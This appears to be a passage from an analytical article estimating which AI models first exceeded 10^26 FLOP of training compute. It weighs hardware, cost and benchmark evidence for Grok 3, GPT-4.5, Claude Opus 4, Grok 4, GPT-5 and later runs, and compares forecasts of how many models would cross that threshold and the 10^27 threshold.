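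The local utility's power forecast provides some evidence of the cluster's size. Hetzner reported that officials at MLGW, the Memphis utility, expected Colossus to draw up to 150 megawatts. In its Grok 4 study, Epoch assumes that an H100 draws 700 watts at peak, that other hardware multiplies this by 2.03, and that cooling and power conversion multiply it by a further 1.2, which gives 1.7 kilowatts per chip. So 150 megawatts would support about 88,000 H100s at peak draw, or about 117,000 at the average draw during training, which Epoch puts at three-quarters of the peak. The forecast is consistent with Musk's figure of 100,000, but officials may have based it on xAI's plans, and it does not establish how many chips were running in September.

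A much smaller cluster could still have crossed the threshold. The 30,000 H100s that one forum commenter had assumed would have performed 1.3×10^26 FLOP in 125 days at 40% utilisation, or 0.96×10^26, just short of the threshold, at 30%. xAI would therefore have missed the threshold only if Musk had overstated the working cluster by a factor of about three, xAI had made no large additions to it during the autumn, and the run had been inefficient.

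xAI could also have used the cluster for experiments, abandoned runs or serving users, none of which counts towards Grok 3's total, and it did not say how it divided the chips' time. If all 100,000 were running at 40% utilisation for 125 days, they performed 4.3×10^26 FLOP in total. Grok 3 would have fallen below 10^26 only if more than three-quarters of that had gone to something else. xAI's engineers would then have had to be wrong about the multiplier too, since 10 times Grok 2's estimated compute is three times the threshold.

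## Other candidates for first, and the runs that followed

Whether Grok 3 was "first" depends on whether the word means the first model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, the first one released, or the first whose compute outsiders could estimate. Epoch dates models by release, so its database cannot show which was trained first. OpenAI probably trained GPT-4.5 first, but released it ten days after Grok 3.

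### GPT-4.5

OpenAI did not disclose GPT-4.5's size or training compute. In its mid-2025 list of models above 10^25 FLOP, Epoch AI estimates the model's training compute at 6.4×10^25 FLOP, about two-thirds of the 10^26 threshold, and labels the estimate "low-precision".

OpenAI's remarks suggest a larger run. Amin Tootoonchian, its chief system architect, said that no single cluster had enough compute for GPT-4.5 and that OpenAI had trained it on several, "aiming for another 10x jump", as quoted by Lockwood in *GPT 4.5*. *OpenAI’s GPT-4.5 Goes Big* also suggests a possible tenfold increase, based on OpenAI's comment that each new order of magnitude of compute brings new capabilities. Ten times Epoch's estimate for GPT-4 is 2.1×10^26 FLOP. But OpenAI may have fallen short of its aim, and its comment about orders of magnitude is not a measurement of GPT-4.5's training compute.

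A separate Epoch AI study of OpenAI's 2024 compute spending provides better evidence. Epoch estimated GPT-4.5's cost from the cluster size and training time, because it had more evidence about these than about the total FLOP. It estimated that OpenAI used 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days, probably from May to September 2024. The estimate of cluster size is based partly on satellite images of a Microsoft site in Goodyear, Arizona.

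Epoch did not convert these ranges into FLOP. At 40% utilisation in 16-bit precision, the low ends of the ranges give 1.2×10^26 FLOP and the high ends give 5.6×10^26. Even with the smallest cluster and the shortest run, utilisation would have to be as low as 21% to produce the figure of 6.4×10^25.

Epoch's other statements also fit the larger run better. Its note on Claude Opus 4 in the same list mentions GPT-4.5 and Grok 3 together as "next-generation" models of possibly comparable scale, although its listed figures for the two differ by a factor of seven. Epoch's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (September 2025) puts the cost of training GPT-4.5 slightly below the roughly $500 million for Grok 4, which Epoch estimates used about 5×10^26 FLOP.

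GPT-4.5 therefore probably exceeded 10^26 FLOP, and if it did, OpenAI very likely reached that threshold before xAI. At 40% utilisation, 10^26 FLOP takes 29 days on 100,000 H100s and 73 days on 40,000, so even with 40,000, a run that started in May would have crossed the threshold by mid-August. xAI did not have its full cluster until September. Grok 3 still came out first, and it had an estimate well above the threshold. Epoch's list still has no such estimate for GPT-4.5.

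### Estimates from benchmark scores

The figure of 6.4×10^25 is so low because Epoch apparently inferred it from GPT-4.5's test results. Epoch lists GPT-4.5 among the models whose compute it estimated this way. For each benchmark, it fits an S-shaped curve relating compute to score, using models whose compute is known. It then uses each curve to find the compute that would normally produce a given model's score, and takes the median across benchmarks. Since newer models get more from the same compute, Epoch fits the curves only to models at least as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family.

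To test the method, Epoch left out models with known training compute one at a time and estimated each one's compute from the rest. The average error was a factor of 2.2, with a 90% interval from 1.1 to 5.0. For Llama 3.1-405B, the method gave 2.6×10^25 FLOP, against a true value of 3.8×10^25. For DeepSeek-V2, a Chinese model, it gave 4.6 times the true value.

The 10^26 FLOP threshold is only 1.6 times Epoch's estimate for GPT-4.5, so an error of average size could put the model above it. If the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the chance that GPT-4.5 exceeded the threshold is about one in three, based on the benchmark evidence alone.

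This method is also likely to underestimate GPT-4.5, because it treats a large model with disappointing scores as a smaller model, and GPT-4.5 did disappoint. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch, believes OpenAI found it worse at coding than one of Anthropic's smaller models. The hardware estimate does not have this problem.

It is harder to tell whether Google's Gemini models passed 10^26 FLOP. Epoch estimates Gemini 1.5 Pro at 1.6×10^25 FLOP from its benchmark scores. The threshold is more than six times that and above the top of the estimate's error interval, so this model was probably below it.

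Google released Gemini 2.0 Pro about two weeks before Grok 3, and it could have been the first model above the threshold, but Epoch gives no estimate of its training compute. The model is newer than those used to fit the curves relating benchmark scores to compute, and better training methods would make its compute look larger than it was. Epoch also gives no estimate for Gemini 2.5 Pro, because reasoning models use extra computation when they answer, and their scores may relate to training compute differently. Epoch says only that both models probably exceeded 10^25 FLOP, based on their performance and Google's resources, so Google may or may not have crossed 10^26 before xAI.

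### Claude Opus 4, Grok 4 and GPT-5

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Epoch lists it at 1.5×10^26 FLOP and labels the estimate "speculative". Epoch starts from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a smaller and older model that it thinks used 1–4×10^25 FLOP. Claude Sonnet 4 may have been a scaled-up successor, and Opus 4 was larger still, so Epoch thinks Opus 4 probably used between 5×10^25 and 2×10^26 FLOP. The middle of that range on a logarithmic scale is exactly 10^26, so the odds that Opus 4 exceeded the threshold are close to even, although its listed figure is above it.

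The case for Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, is much stronger. Epoch AI estimates that training it took 246 million H100-hours and cost $490 million. It got the same cost using rental prices of around $2 per chip-hour as it did using the depreciation of purchased chips plus electricity. The run used an estimated 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity.

Epoch's total of about 5×10^26 FLOP for Grok 4 raises the same difficulty as its Grok 3 estimate. At 40% of their 16-bit peak, H100s would perform only 3.5×10^26 FLOP in 246 million hours. But even the lower figure is well above 10^26.

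Epoch thinks GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, very likely used less training compute than GPT-4.5. Earlier generations of GPT had each used about 100 times as much as the one before.

Epoch's explanation is that post-training had become a better use of compute. Developers had typically spent about 100 times as much on pretraining as on post-training. Around September 2024, the techniques behind reasoning models made it possible to get the same performance with a tenth of the pretraining, by Epoch's rough estimate. In its example, a developer that had needed $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training could now match the result with only $20 million of pretraining and the same $2 million of post-training.

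OpenAI could have applied these techniques to GPT-4.5 itself, but Epoch argues that this would have taken too long. Each post-training experiment requires more computation on a larger model, and good training problems take time to collect. OpenAI was also under pressure from Anthropic, whose models were better at coding, so it did as much post-training as it could on a smaller model.

Epoch gives no FLOP figure for GPT-5. A tenth of the hardware range for GPT-4.5 is 1.2–5.6×10^25 FLOP, so GPT-5 could have had substantial post-training and still stayed below 10^26. It was probably below the threshold, unless the count includes compute used by other models that helped to train it. Epoch points out that a large model may generate training data for a smaller one, and it is unclear whether the large model's compute should count towards the smaller one's.

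### Larger runs in 2026

In September 2026, Epoch AI still described Grok 4 as the largest known training run. A month later, the New York Times published a higher figure for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. In the newsletter post *AI*, Parekh (2026) reports the newspaper's figure as nearly an octillion calculations, or just under 10^27. He also gives 18 quintillion for GPT-1 and a fifty-million-fold increase since then, which works out at 9×10^26, almost twice the estimate for Grok 4.

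A newspaper's figure is weaker evidence than a statement by OpenAI, but this one agrees with Epoch's September 2025 prediction that GPT-6 would use more compute than GPT-4.5. Epoch reasoned that post-training could not keep growing so fast for much more than another year. An analyst on an online forum thinks Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 probably used 1.3×10^27 FLOP, but that estimate is based on assumptions about the hardware available in 2026, with no direct evidence about the run.

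xAI, now called SpaceXAI, has disclosed the size of several models but not their training compute. In November 2025, Musk said that Grok 5 would have 6 trillion parameters, double the base model of Grok 3 and Grok 4, according to 凤凰网's *Grok 5，究竟能有多强？* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site. That gives Grok 3 about 3 trillion parameters, a number missing when Epoch made its estimate. If every parameter worked on every token, 5.6 trillion training tokens would be enough for 10^26 FLOP. If only a tenth did, as can happen in a mixture-of-experts model, it would take 56 trillion. Without the number of tokens and the share of active parameters, the disclosure does not improve the estimate.

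SpaceXAI launched its next major release, Grok 4.5, in July 2026, according to Moon (2026), *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5, its first built with Cursor's help*. The model has 1.5 trillion parameters, according to Free Press Journal's *Grok 4.5 Enters Private Beta At SpaceX & Tesla*, which is half as many as Grok 3. Musk said in April 2026 that models with 6 and 10 trillion parameters were training on Colossus 2, the company's newer data centre. He had planned to release Grok 5 in the first quarter of 2026, but it had not come out as of early December.

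### Forecasts of how many models would cross

Two forecasts from the spring of 2025 tried to predict how quickly other models would follow Grok 3. The numbers of models above 10^26 FLOP are cumulative:

| Forecast | End of 2025 | End of 2026 | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and Manning, April 2025 | 7 (3–11) | 24 (12–38) | 81 (45–148) by the end of 2028 |
| Epoch, May 2025 | about 10 | about 30 (10–80) | 235 (61–528) by 2030 |

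The ranges mean different things. Kumar and Manning give 90% intervals, while Epoch's are the results of a conservative and an aggressive scenario.

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) starts from the world's total AI compute. Kumar and Manning expected this to grow about 4.1x a year, and they assigned 40% of it in 2025 and 2026 to training models for release. They gave the largest run between 5% and 50% of that share and divided the rest among models of different sizes in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023. In those years, models within a factor of ten of the largest used about 90% of the training compute. They ran the simulation 1,000 times.

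Their 90% intervals contained every count they checked for 2020 to 2023, but this is a weaker test of the model because they had fitted it to data that included those years.

Epoch AI began with the largest run instead. It projected the cost of the biggest cluster, the computation a dollar would buy and the length of the run. It then projected how many notable models developers would publish each year, and estimated their sizes from how far past models fell below the largest. In the conservative scenario, investment stalls once the clusters under construction are finished, and the biggest cluster in 2030 costs $30 billion, compared with $1 trillion in the aggressive scenario. For the first few years, the result depends mostly on how many developers come within a factor of ten of the leader.

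Epoch counts a base model and its post-trained versions as one model, so the forecast covers new pretraining runs rather than products. DeepSeek-R1, for example, does not count separately from the model it was built on.

The known count of models above 10^26 FLOP is far lower than either central forecast. Grok 3 and Claude Opus 4 are the only two models with a figure above that threshold on Epoch's mid-2025 list. Grok 4 brings the count to three by the end of 2025, which is the bottom of Kumar and Manning's interval. Including GPT-4.5 on the hardware evidence brings it to four, and GPT-6 Astra brings it to five by late 2026, half the total in Epoch's conservative scenario.

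This does not show that the forecasters were wrong about what companies trained. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, Epoch updated its full database on 24 November 2026, and it now covers more than 3,700 models. It may hold estimates that the older list lacks. Both forecasts also extrapolate from models with compute estimates. In 2023, Epoch had estimates for 44 of the 70 notable base models. If developers reveal less than they used to, the count will fall short even if the runs take place.

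### Forecasts of a run above 10^27

Kumar and Manning expected no model above 10^27 FLOP by the end of 2025 and two by the end of 2026, with an interval of zero to five. You was more cautious, telling Transformer in 2025 that he did not expect a pretraining run of that size until 2027. He said it would need at least 200,000 GPUs, and that OpenAI had about 500,000 at the start of 2025. Using around half of them for three months would have been "pretty irresponsible", he said, because the company also needed chips for experiments and serving users. Transformer mentions suggestions that xAI had already completed such a run but calls them dubious.

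At 40% utilisation in 16-bit, 200,000 H100s would need almost five months to perform 10^27 FLOP. Epoch estimates that the largest known data centre in 2026, which Amazon runs for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, has the equivalent of about 700,000 H100s. At the same utilisation, it could do the same computation in six weeks.

The RAND Forecasting Initiative's public forecasting question *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025) asks whether anyone will train a model with at least 10^27 FLOP before June 2027. The organisers rely on the developer's statement of how much compute it used. If there is none, they wait for an estimate from Epoch. The answer may therefore depend on small differences between estimates. The reported figure for GPT-6 Astra would reach 10^27 if it were about 11% higher.

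### Missing disclosures

A shortage of chips cannot explain why so few models have a public estimate above 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how many H100-equivalents five leading developers were using at the end of 2025: about 1.7 million at OpenAI, 1.6 million at Google DeepMind, 1.2 million at Anthropic, 1 million at Meta's AI lab and 615,000 at SpaceXAI. A tenth of SpaceXAI's fleet, the smallest of the five, could perform 10^26 FLOP in 48 days at 40% utilisation. In December 2025, Lee (2025) calculated in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* that the largest data centre alone could do more than 20 runs the size of GPT-4's each month. Twenty such runs add up to four times the threshold.

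Companies can use this capacity for things other than large training runs. Epoch found that most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than to the final training runs for its models, and about half of its total compute in 2025 went to serving users. A company with enough chips for a larger run may also prefer a smaller one, as GPT-5 shows. So part of the gap between the forecasts and the count for 2025 is probably due to companies doing fewer large runs than forecast.

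For 2026, developers' silence about compute is the more likely explanation. Leading developers have far more compute, and the reasons for keeping GPT-5 small were temporary. Outsiders' usual methods of estimating compute also fail for the newest models. Eight of the 33 models in Epoch's list have no compute figure, and all eight come from OpenAI and Google, the two developers with the most compute.

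Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet a week after Grok 3. Within days, it told Ethan Mollick, a professor who writes about AI, that the model had cost a few tens of millions of dollars and would not count as a 10^26 FLOP model, in a note quoted by Willison (2025). The cost alone would not have settled the matter, because Epoch's range for the model, which is based on that cost, reaches up to 10^26 FLOP. Anthropic added that future models would be much bigger.
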